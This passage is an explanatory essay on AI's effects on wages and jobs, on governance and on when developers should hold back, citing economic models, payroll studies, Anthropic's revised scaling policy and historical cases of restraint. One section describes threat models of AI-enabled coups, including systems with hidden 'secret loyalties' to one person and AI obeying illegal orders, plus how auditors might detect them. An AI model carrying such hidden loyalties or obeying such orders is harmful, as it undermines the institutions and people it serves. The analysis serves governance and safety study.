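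In their model of automation, machines do a share *A* of all tasks and workers do the rest. With *K* units of machinery and *L* units of labour:

Output = (*K*/*A*)^*A* × (*L*/(1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*)

Machine owners earn a share *A* of the output, and workers earn the rest. The table applies the formula to an economy with 40 units of machinery and 60 of labour, where firms would automate 40% of tasks without intervention.

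| Tasks automated | Total output | Workers earn | Owners earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| 5% | 71.7 | 68.1 | 3.6 |

Reducing automation from 40% to 30% of tasks lowers output by about 2% but raises workers' income by 14%. Below about 17% of tasks, reducing automation further also lowers workers' income, because output falls faster than workers' share of it rises.

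In the model, AI assistants can lower wages, and better machines can sometimes raise wages more than better assistants do. An assistant that makes each worker more productive lowers pay if customers buy only a little more of the service when it gets cheaper, because firms then need fewer workers. Korinek and Stiglitz say this seems to have happened to ride-hailing drivers. Better machines can raise wages when production needs both machines and workers and neither can easily replace the other, because improving the machines makes labour the scarcer of the two.

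The case for steering technology is stronger when workers have bargaining power. Korinek and Stiglitz show that a firm may then choose a less efficient technology because it makes workers easier to replace. Preventing that choice could raise both wages and output.

In the later version of their paper, however, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering helps most where social safety nets work badly. Steering at first becomes more useful as technology reduces the value of labour, but beyond a certain point governments should rely more on redistribution. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, keeping wages up would mean giving up much output. The economic rule would then matter less, and people would depend on governments' willingness to share the gains.

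### Replacing a specialist and enabling a generalist

London taxi drivers studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets and pass a test called the Knowledge. This gave them an advantage over other drivers until digital maps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone, and taxi drivers' wages fell. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb point out that the same technology let millions of other people earn money by driving. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

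In their model, a firm needs two tasks done, one that only a specialist can do well and one that anyone can do. Once AI takes over the specialist's task, ordinary workers can do the job, and total wages can rise even though specialists lose their premium. This requires a large supply of ordinary workers. If every worker is already a specialist, automation can lower wages, as Brynjolfsson fears. Employers can also bargain down specialists' pay by threatening to install the AI, even if they never do.

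An invented example shows how much depends on demand. Ten eye specialists each screen 4,000 patients a year for signs of disease and earn $240,000. A hospital group then buys software that reads the scans, so nurses can do the screening. The specialists move to jobs that pay $180,000 and together lose $600,000 a year. Each nurse also screens 4,000 patients a year and earns $90,000 instead of $70,000.

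If the number of patients stays at 40,000, ten nurses gain a total of $200,000, but workers as a group lose $400,000. If cheaper screening raises the number to 160,000, forty nurses gain a total of $800,000, and workers as a group gain $200,000. The same software passes the economic rule only if the number of patients at least triples, which its developer can't find out by examining the program.

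### Employment evidence in 2026

The most detailed evidence about AI and jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

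Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

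Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used Anthropic's records of whether people have its model, Claude, do a task for them or work with it on the task. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks. For workers over 40, employment grew somewhat faster where people used Claude as a collaborator. But the pattern for collaborative use is mixed in more recent records.

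Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. For young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. It shrinks to about 9 points when they account for how many people in each occupation went to college. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be part of how AI affects jobs, since AI is good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients.

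Other researchers disagree about the cause and even the direction of the effect. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) think it is a mistake to blame AI for young workers' difficulties. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that Johnston and Makridis, using American data up to 2024, found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. It also cites Tucker, who found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT's release, though adjusted figures suggest some of the decline may have started earlier. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, says researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

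Employers and governments have enough evidence to justify watching entry-level hiring closely, but not enough to tell which kinds of AI they should hold back. People use Claude both to replace work and to assist with it, so the rule of preferring AI that adds to human work is easier to apply to a product or a workplace than to a general-purpose model.

### Proposals for pro-worker AI

Some economists think designers can still do a lot to favour workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Two of the three AI products they imagine for aircraft mechanics show the difference. An airline could use either to keep its planes flying. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, with the eventual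 aim of replacing that worker with a robot. The other needs a trained mechanic's expertise. It studies the mechanic's photographs and notes, recommends tests, fills in paperwork and sets practice problems.

They divide new technologies into five categories: those that make workers more productive, make machines more productive, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks for humans. Only those that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker. For example, computer networks and automatic heating systems created work for electricians who learned to install them.

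In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans says he thinks the definition contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people a skill can make the skill worth less. Schools did this to literacy, which paid well when it was rare, yet hardly anyone thinks universal education was bad for workers. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict a product's effects. Acemoglu and his co-authors offer an AI teaching aid as a good example of pro-worker AI, but it might let less skilled people teach, which would put it in a category whose effects on workers they consider mixed.

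People can tell before a product's release whether it needs a trained user. This helps predict whose skills will lose value, but not what will happen to workers' total income.

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that AI is better suited to helping experts than replacing them, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while an assistant can be useful despite occasional mistakes. The need for near-flawless automation gives doctors and teachers some protection from being replaced today, but that protection will weaken as AI becomes more reliable.

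Their nine policy proposals include investing in health care and education, protecting workers' expertise from being copied, and reforming taxes. Gans complains that such lists are not clearly connected to a failure in the market for AI. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) also expresses doubt that officials could predict how a technology will affect jobs.

These criticisms apply least to tax reform. Korinek and Stiglitz note that labour is the most heavily taxed input in the economy, which encourages firms to replace workers even when machines are no more productive. A government could correct this imbalance without guessing which inventions will help workers.

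### When rulers need people less

A government that takes power by force usually needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry on working and engineers to keep the electricity running. Their ability to refuse protects everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three ways it could happen:

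- *Singular loyalty*: institutions replace people with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. A robot army might follow an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse.
- *Secret loyalty*: someone builds AI systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly serve one person. The army or the civil service might then adopt them without knowing.
- *Exclusive access*: a few officials or company leaders are the only people with AI that surpasses experts at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking.

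The number of people a plot needs affects its chance of staying secret. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 500 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is under 1%. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance is 82%. Real people influence each other, so the figures would differ, but each person whom AI replaces is one fewer who might refuse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could slowly lose power without anyone planning it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. Each company or ministry may have a good reason to replace some of its people with AI, and rivals may overtake any that doesn't. As people become less necessary, institutions have less reason to respond to them. The effects also reinforce each other,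 because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence the laws meant to protect them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the effect of AI that replaces human work to the *resource curse*. Governments that live on oil revenue often do less for ordinary citizens than governments that depend on taxing them, because the oil brings in money whether or not the population is healthy and educated. AI could have the same effect on a wider scale. For example, if a year of schooling costs $10,000 and eventually brings in $15,000 in extra taxes, even a selfish government would pay for it. If AI made the pupil's future work worth so little that the extra taxes fell to $4,000, the government would pay only if it cared about the pupil or feared the voters.

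Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that this loss of revenue could extend beyond taxes on wages, and that the taxes now funding governments may stop working one after another as AI transforms the economy.

People can lose economic importance without losing political power. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it discovered oil, and it has used the revenue for its citizens' benefit. But pensioners live in countries where soldiers, police officers and officials are still people, many of whom have elderly parents. Their treatment is weak evidence of what would happen in a country where a president could ignore an election and rely on machines to enforce the decision.

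Spreading political power is therefore more urgent than preserving jobs. People who lose their jobs can still vote for redistribution if they keep their political power. If they lose that power, they may have no way to protect either, even if they keep their jobs for a few more years.

### How widely to spread a powerful system

Preventing a few people from controlling AI can mean giving it to more people, some of whom might use it to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises this problem for Buterin's preference for decentralised technology. Like Buterin, Drago and Laine want to avert AI catastrophes with defences that do not require central control, but spreading an AI system is dangerous if no such defence exists.

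Access to an AI system can be shared among a few organisations, rather than kept by one or given to everyone. For illustration, suppose a single organisation with exclusive access has a 4% chance each year of using the system to seize power, and that this risk is inversely proportional to the number of independent organisations with access, since they can resist each other. Suppose each organisation also has a 0.01% chance each year of letting the system cause a catastrophe. The total yearly risk is then about 4% with one organisation, 0.4% with twenty and 9.5% with a thousand. Expanding access from one organisation to twenty removes nearly all the risk of a seizure of power, and expanding it further mostly adds to the risk of misuse.

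The customers' independence matters more than their number, because supplying AI to twenty organisations that all obey the same president would spread power no further than supplying it to one. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their most advanced systems with several different stakeholders, which would let a legislature use AI to examine a minister's plans. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That way, a fault or secret loyalty in one supplier's systems would not affect the whole army.

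Giving cyber defenders early access to a model keeps it from criminals, but it also gives a small group abilities that nobody else has. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the possibility that someone with such abilities could disable or take over many autonomous military systems at once during a constitutional crisis. Publishing the model would help attackers too. A better response would be to also let organisations independent of the government and the developer, such as foreign security agencies and university researchers, use the model without receiving a copy.

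### What developers can see before release

Knowing what a product does is not enough to predict its effect on labour. Korinek (2023) lists five kinds of effect to consider. *Direct effects* fall on workers at the firm that adopts the AI. *Demand effects* follow if lower prices bring in more customers. *Vertical effects* reach suppliers and business customers, and *horizontal effects* reach competitors. *Factor reallocation* occurs when displaced workers and capital move elsewhere. A developer can estimate the direct effects from a trial at one company, but most of the others appear only after the product has spread.

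The effect on political power may be easier to predict, because some of its causes are part of the system or the terms on which the developer supplies it. An outside inspector could check four things before an army, police force or ministry started using an AI system:

1. How many people does it replace whose refusal could have stopped an abuse?
2. Will it refuse illegal orders from the head of the institution, and from its own developer?
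3. Can independent auditors examine its training and test it for secret loyalties?
4. Do courts, legislators or rival institutions have systems of similar ability?

An AI system that plans bus routes would raise few concerns on any of these four questions. One that commands police drones could fail all of them, even if it worked perfectly and created thousands of well-paid maintenance jobs.

Good answers would not guarantee safety. A secret loyalty might activate only in circumstances the auditors never tested, and a later update could remove a system's refusal to obey illegal orders. General models are also harder to assess than police drones, because a minister could use the same model to monitor a journalist that the journalist uses to investigate the minister. An inspector would learn more from the contract than from the model, because the contract would show who may change the model's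 instructions, who keeps the records of what it did, and whether anyone outside the ministry can read those records.

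## When to hold back although others may not

A company that refuses to build police drones without safeguards against illegal orders may lose the contract to a less scrupulous one. People who work on risky AI often defend it on the same grounds, saying that if they don't build it, someone worse will. But having many possible builders can also be a reason to hold back, because the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one has overestimated the benefits.

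### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

The argument has four premises:

1. If a careful developer holds back, somebody else will build the system.
2. They will finish it at nearly the same time.
3. Their system will do more harm.
4. The careful developer's own work does not speed them up.

The argument for going ahead also assumes that the careful system replaces the careless one. Suppose a careful laboratory's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has an 8% chance. If the rival will certainly build its system when the careful laboratory holds back, and only then, going ahead lowers the risk from 8% to 5%. If the rival has only a 60% chance of stepping in, holding back is slightly safer, with a risk of 4.8%. If the rival builds its system regardless, going ahead raises the risk from 8% to about 12.6%.

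People often assume too easily that others will develop a technology if they don't. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without an explicit agreement to abstain. Grace concludes that economic forces push technology forward less strongly than most people think. Her examples are weaker evidence about AI because it already earns companies a great deal of money.

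A person can also be wrong about a particular rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, but at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which prompted Britain's bomb project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that he later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

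The second premise is stronger for the leading AI models. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on cyber tests within about a month, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months at most. If one laboratory stops for a year and its nearest rival is two months behind, the world gets the capability only two months later. The premise is weaker for applications that companies neglect and for methods that only one group understands. Grace thinks even a short delay can be valuable, because politics and public opinion sometimes change quickly.

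It is harder to judge whether a rival would do more harm, since every laboratory can think of itself as the careful one. The builder's good intentions also matter less if nobody knows how to control the system. Grace argues that the values of the person who switches on superhuman agents hardly matter if those agents would pursue harmful goals of their own.

A careful developer can speed up its rivals by publishing useful research, proving that a product sells, or frightening them into investing more. Rivals also copy restraint, at least in their written policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023.

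### When racing pays

Grace uses a simple game to show how a technology's danger affects the case for racing. Two players each decide whether to build it, and building lowers a player's payoff by 1. If only one builds it and the world survives, the builder takes 10 from the other player. If the technology destroys everything, both lose 10. If neither builds it, both get 0.

| Chance that building destroys everything | You build alone | Both build | Only your rival builds |
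|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

With these payoffs, building is best at 0% risk and holding back is best at 100%, regardless of what your rival does. At 50%, it is best to match your rival. If they build, building gets you −6 rather than −10, and if they hold back, holding back gets you 0 rather than −1. Matching your rival is best whenever the risk is between 45% and 90%.

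The numbers are invented, and they make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, building alone would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 8%. But if your rival was going to build anyway, building too would still be worthwhile up to a risk of 90%, because the game is set up so that a second builder adds no danger. That assumption is wrong if racing makes both sides careless.

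Grace also built a more detailed model in which laboratories divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, an unaligned system has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. The careful laboratory should still put all its effort into safety, even though it then cannot win the race, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival and reduces the danger more than winning would. This depends on the rival using the work, so a laboratory relying on this result should make its safety methods cheap and easy to adopt.

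### The unilateralist's curse

People can do too much even when they have no wish to win a race. Bostrom and colleagues describe a group whose members all want the best for everyone, and any of whom can start a project alone. Each member estimates the project's value, with some error, and starts it if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

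Let *V* be the project's true value, *N* the number of people who could start it, and *F* the cumulative distribution of their errors, which are independent of each other. Then:

Chance that somebody acts = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose ten people estimate the value of a project whose true value is −1, with independent, normally distributed errors (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each has a 16% chance of thinking the project is good, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. The table compares this with other ways of deciding, and with a project whose true value is +1.

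| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 82% | Almost 100% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| At least six of the ten | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 18% |

Requiring six of the ten to agree nearly always stops the harmful project and still lets the good one through. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, hold a vote or follow an existing law or custom that gives someone the decision. They can follow the resulting decision without changing their own opinion.

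Someone who can't consult the others can imagine how they would vote. Another approach is to assume that everyone else has decided against the project and ask whether it still looks good. In an example where projects are as likely to be good as bad, the best policy for four people is for each to act only if they estimate the project's value at above 1, rather than above 0. For a project worth −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9%.

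The advice to hold back and the replacement argument lead to opposite conclusions when other people could also build the project. What those people have done so far helps to decide between the two. If nine laboratories have examined a project and rejected it, the tenth has evidence that the project is bad and less reason to expect that another lab will build it. If the nine are already building it, their choice is only weak evidence that the project is good, because they may be building it just because they fear each other.

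### When deferring goes wrong

The low figure for majority voting assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same misleading test, they would all be right or all be wrong. A harmful project would then have a 16% chance of going ahead whether it needed one supporter or six. AI laboratories use many of the same benchmarks and have similar commercial interests, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges. A vote limited to people able to build a system also excludes those who never acquired the ability because they decided early that building it was a bad idea.

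Vetoes produce the opposite error. If any of the ten can block the good project, it has only an 18% chance of going ahead, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. A company safety review that gave every department a veto would have the same fault.

History gives another reason for doubt. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed publication. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* discusses Bostrom and colleagues' concession that they can't show their principle would have improved history. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies already discouraged independent thinking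 too much. Both points are plausible, but neither shows whether today's AI researchers are too independent or too deferential.

The need for secrecy can make consultation impossible. A scientist who has found a dangerous method may not know who else has found it, and asking widely would reveal the method. The scientist could instead imagine how the others would vote, which avoids the leak, but people tend to overestimate how many others share their views.

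### Whether to publish a method

Suppose several researchers each develop the same method for finding the parts of an AI model that cause a particular behaviour. Auditors could use it to uncover hidden deception, but companies could also use it to build more capable agents. Publishing is almost impossible to undo, so one optimistic researcher can decide to publish for all the others.

This has happened with more dangerous knowledge. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They thought undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

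Before publishing a method, an AI researcher should find out whether other groups have kept it quiet, and why. They may have seen a danger that she has missed, or they may only want to protect a product. If nobody else has the method, their silence is not evidence of anything, and she should instead estimate how soon somebody would rediscover it. She can ask a few colleagues who understand the method and have nothing to gain from its publication.

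In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed judging safety research by how much it improves safety relative to general capabilities, not by its safety gain alone. Comparing the two gains requires a common unit, such as years of ordinary progress. Suppose a method adds 10 points to a safety score and 2 to a capability score. If ordinary progress adds 5 points a year to the safety score and 8 to the capability score, the method advances safety by two years and capability by three months. If ordinary progress instead adds 40 points a year to the safety score and 2 to the capability score, the method advances safety by three months and capability by a year. The same experimental results could therefore support publishing the method in the first case and withholding it in the second.

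Even this calculation depends on good measures of both safety and capability, and many safety benchmarks mostly track capability. It also leaves out what people do with the method after publication. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt methods that make their agents more capable, but perhaps none to look for hidden deception. Sales of a safer model may also fund a more powerful one. A researcher can estimate these effects only roughly, so a small advantage for safety is not a good reason to publish, though a large one might be.

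She could also publish part of the work, such as the evidence that the method works, and give the full method only to safety teams and outside auditors. In the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on those papers. In the 1940s, some physicists sent their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but asked the journals to delay publication. Grace suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Researchers would still get the credit, so they would have one less selfish reason to publish.

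Withholding the method also has drawbacks. A large laboratory may soon rediscover it while small groups of safety researchers still lack it. The researcher could set a date to review the decision, because the case for secrecy weakens as more people learn the method.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in 2023 as a set of *if-then commitments*. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need certain safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause but kept its existing safeguards.

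The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a form of the replacement argument as the main reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

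Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later models. For instance, the research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

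Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks the old policy gave the company the wrong incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and putting the required security in place could have meant pausing for years. The prospect of such a long pause gives a company a reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable targets work better, and credits the old policy with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

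Incentives are a better reason for the change than competition. A promise that encourages a company to misjudge its own models can make those models more dangerous, even if the company never openly breaks the promise. The competition argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, but they could say the same about themselves. One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that a company's caution can change, and that a developer is no longer cautious if it keeps up with a reckless rival by moving just as fast.

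Other critics worry more about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments. Another reader of Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replies that he always expected major revisions and never counted on a voluntary pause. The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

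In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change to Anthropic's commitment to pause, but became more positive. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer openness about this to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the regular risk reports Anthropic now publishes, although the company still largely assesses itself.

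OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 show that a leading company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals, but not that it could stop for the years Karnofsky had in mind.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A company can make a *conditional commitment*, which is a promise to take a precaution if its rivals do the same or if it is far enough ahead of them. Anthropic's policy now contains three:

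- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety, and delay its own models until it can.
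- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

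Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could weaken them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same behaviour if everyone knew what everyone else was doing, but when the evidence is unclear, the old policy favours caution while the new one lets the company continue.

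Anthropic recognises that evidence about rivals will often be unclear. The second promise can also easily stop applying, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five did would be only 33%. One reckless company could release Anthropic from this promise, and probably from the first one too if that company was close behind.

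Conditional promises are most useful in the middle range of Grace's game, where each player wants to build only if the other does. Two laboratories could both prefer to wait but still race because neither trusts the other. Each could promise to stop once the other had promised the same, but both promises would need to take effect on the same date, or each laboratory might wait for the other to go first. The laboratories would also need an inspector they both trusted, since neither can see inside the other's data centres.

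Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its recommendations to the whole industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that if the company believes this, it should push harder for regulation.

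## How the rules fare on past technologies

Past technologies provide some of the evidence on whether a laboratory can hold back while its rivals go ahead. Sceptics point to the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union had four years after the United States, while optimists point to human cloning, which hardly anyone has pursued. Examples are easy to find for either side, so a fair test of a rule has to limit the tester's freedom to choose them.

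### Designing a fair test

Someone testing a rule on past technologies should fix its wording before looking at any case. Otherwise they can make "avoid what cannot be reversed" fit any outcome, since burning coal and storing nuclear waste both have permanent effects. They should judge each decision by what people knew at the time. They should also include cases where restraint failed and cases where it did harm, because successes alone can't show how often restraint goes wrong. Finally, they have to estimate what would have happened if people had decided differently, because nobody can observe it.

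A good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was right, either. If a precaution guards against a 10% chance of disaster, nine times out of ten nothing would have gone wrong without it, and people will call it a waste of money.

Judging by what people knew at the time is hard because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called part of this "creeping determinism". According to *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, people who know an outcome come up with explanations that make it look inevitable, and one school of psychologists thinks that warning people about the bias doesn't help. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on the bias, and notes that safety experts often blame it for accident reports that teach too little.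 In one exception, reported in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable afterwards, although their memories of their own predictions still shifted towards what had happened. Documents written before the outcome are therefore much better evidence of what people knew than anyone's later recollections.

Choosing cases by their outcome causes a different error. Scholars of development had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and restrained their trade unions, and many concluded that controlling labour helps growth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) added the slow-growing countries and found that they repressed labour just as often. Someone who studies only technologies that people gave up can make the same mistake, for example by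 crediting public protest without checking how often protest failed. Picking a handful of cases at random doesn't solve the problem. Seawright and Gerring (2008) point out in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that very small random samples have serious problems of their own.

Eight cases prove little, even if the tester chooses them well. A coin gets at least six of eight right 14.5% of the time. If someone tries six rules that are no better than a coin, and their results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one scores that well. A good rule that is right three quarters of the time will still score below six of eight in about a third of such tests.

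A few cases are more useful for refuting a claim that something never happens than for estimating how often it does. One clear example of restraint disproves "every profitable technology gets built", but it can't show how often restraint works. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that the differences between the two can also be informative. For example, it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

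### Technologies that people resisted

The research group AI Impacts collects cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. It has investigated three, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
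| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, protest movements and regulators |
| Human challenge trials for Covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives in total | Ethics boards |

The geoengineering case concerns spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Until 2006, scientists had a taboo against publishing on it, and only one or two papers appeared a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than fifty papers appeared a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) adds that researchers tried twice after 2010 to run outdoor experiments, and that opponents helped stop both.

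In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers and get an answer in about two months. IFP, an American think tank, cites a review of trials from 1980 to 2023 that found no deaths among more than 15,000 participants. AI Impacts (2023) blames the delay on the incentives of ethics boards, which attract criticism if they approve a trial that goes badly but get little credit for one that saves lives.

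Its estimate of the harm is less convincing. It assumes that researchers could have finished preparing a Covid challenge trial by July 2020, but it also says preparation takes at least eight months. They would have had to start in November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. On the fastest normal schedule, a challenge trial would have finished no earlier than the ordinary trials did. The larger savings therefore depend on skipping most of the preparation, for example by exposing volunteers directly to patients.

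AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws three main lessons from these cases. Social norms can outweigh very large incentives, especially when regulators can enforce the norms. Scientists have most influence early, when a field is small and a few prestigious people set its limits. Keeping a technology out of use slows its development, since engineers learn to make things cheaply by making them. Restraint can last without a world government. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* finds that most of the global pauses on record have lasted about 50 years, while progress in other industries continued.

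Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes a much larger collection, including weather weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed further investigation. He thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and forget those they only planned. Some past predictions were also too pessimistic. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up.

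Many of these technologies may not have been worth the money. Poor batteries are a likelier reason that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century than the one Maas suggests, which is that petrol cars seemed more masculine. Maas accepts that governments dropped some projects because they thought them unworkable or too expensive, but argues that treaties, public pressure and fear of the risks led them to drop others. AI Impacts calls uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that its own cases show strong resistance to temptation. A cooler planet would be worth trillions to the world, for example, but AI Impacts estimates that a large country that paid for geoengineering would gain only about $10 billion a year on net.

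The cases can also go out of date. The taboo on geoengineering among climate scientists may not restrain investors. In an opinion piece, CleanTechnica (2026) complains that private companies such as Stardust are developing the technology with almost no regulation.

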